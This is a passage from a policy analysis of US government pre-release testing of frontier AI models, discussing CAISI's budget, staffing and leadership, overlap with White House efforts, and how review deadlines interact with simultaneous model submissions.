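As long as the most capable models are American, reviewing them shows officials what attackers will probably be able to download half a year later. Defenders need that time, and power companies could use it to first fix the weaknesses that the American model finds most easily. Officials can also test a Chinese open-weight model as soon as it appears, without its developer's permission, but by then they can only warn people about it.

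These replies work better for hacking than for biological weapons, because a repaired controller stays repaired when the open model arrives, while a filter on an American model doesn't protect anyone from a Chinese model without one. If open models reach the same level in biology, the benefit of reviewing the American model largely disappears, and governments will have to rely on controls such as DNA screening. The objection also becomes stronger as the lead over open models shrinks. If the lead were one month, a 30-day review would end just as attackers got an equivalent model, before partners had started their repairs.

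### Whether there are enough reviewers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each expert cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The House draft would have provided $100 million a year and let the centre pay experts more than the usual government limits.

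The centre, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also lacks a permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre's workload grew in May, when three more developers signed testing agreements (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

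In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others hope that it will gain influence and money. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials also think the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Such duplication would waste scarce expertise, because few people understand both frontier models and classified threats.

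Hiring more reviewers takes time, because a new expert may wait months for a security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists wants to bring in federally funded research centres, which already have suitable staff under Defense Department contracts and so could add reviewers faster than a new agency could recruit them. Developing the tests may take longer, since Khan expects the missing evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors to need several years.

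Even a review that normally takes 20 days can miss a 30-day deadline if several models arrive together. Suppose one team can examine one model at a time, and three companies each submit a model on the same day. The team finishes on days 20, 40 and 60. If developers may release after 30 days, the team will be halfway through the second model and won't have started the third when both reach the public. The reviews of Fable and GPT-5.6 probably overlapped in a similar way around the start of June, since they came so close together.

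King & Spalding points out that Warner's S.5061 does not specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days. Extending the window to 45 days would let the single team finish two of the three models. Three teams could finish all three in 20 days, so the window could stay short. The extra teams would be idle for part of the year, but the $100 million a year in the House draft is less than the $164 million that a 30-day delay to the hypothetical biology model would cost.
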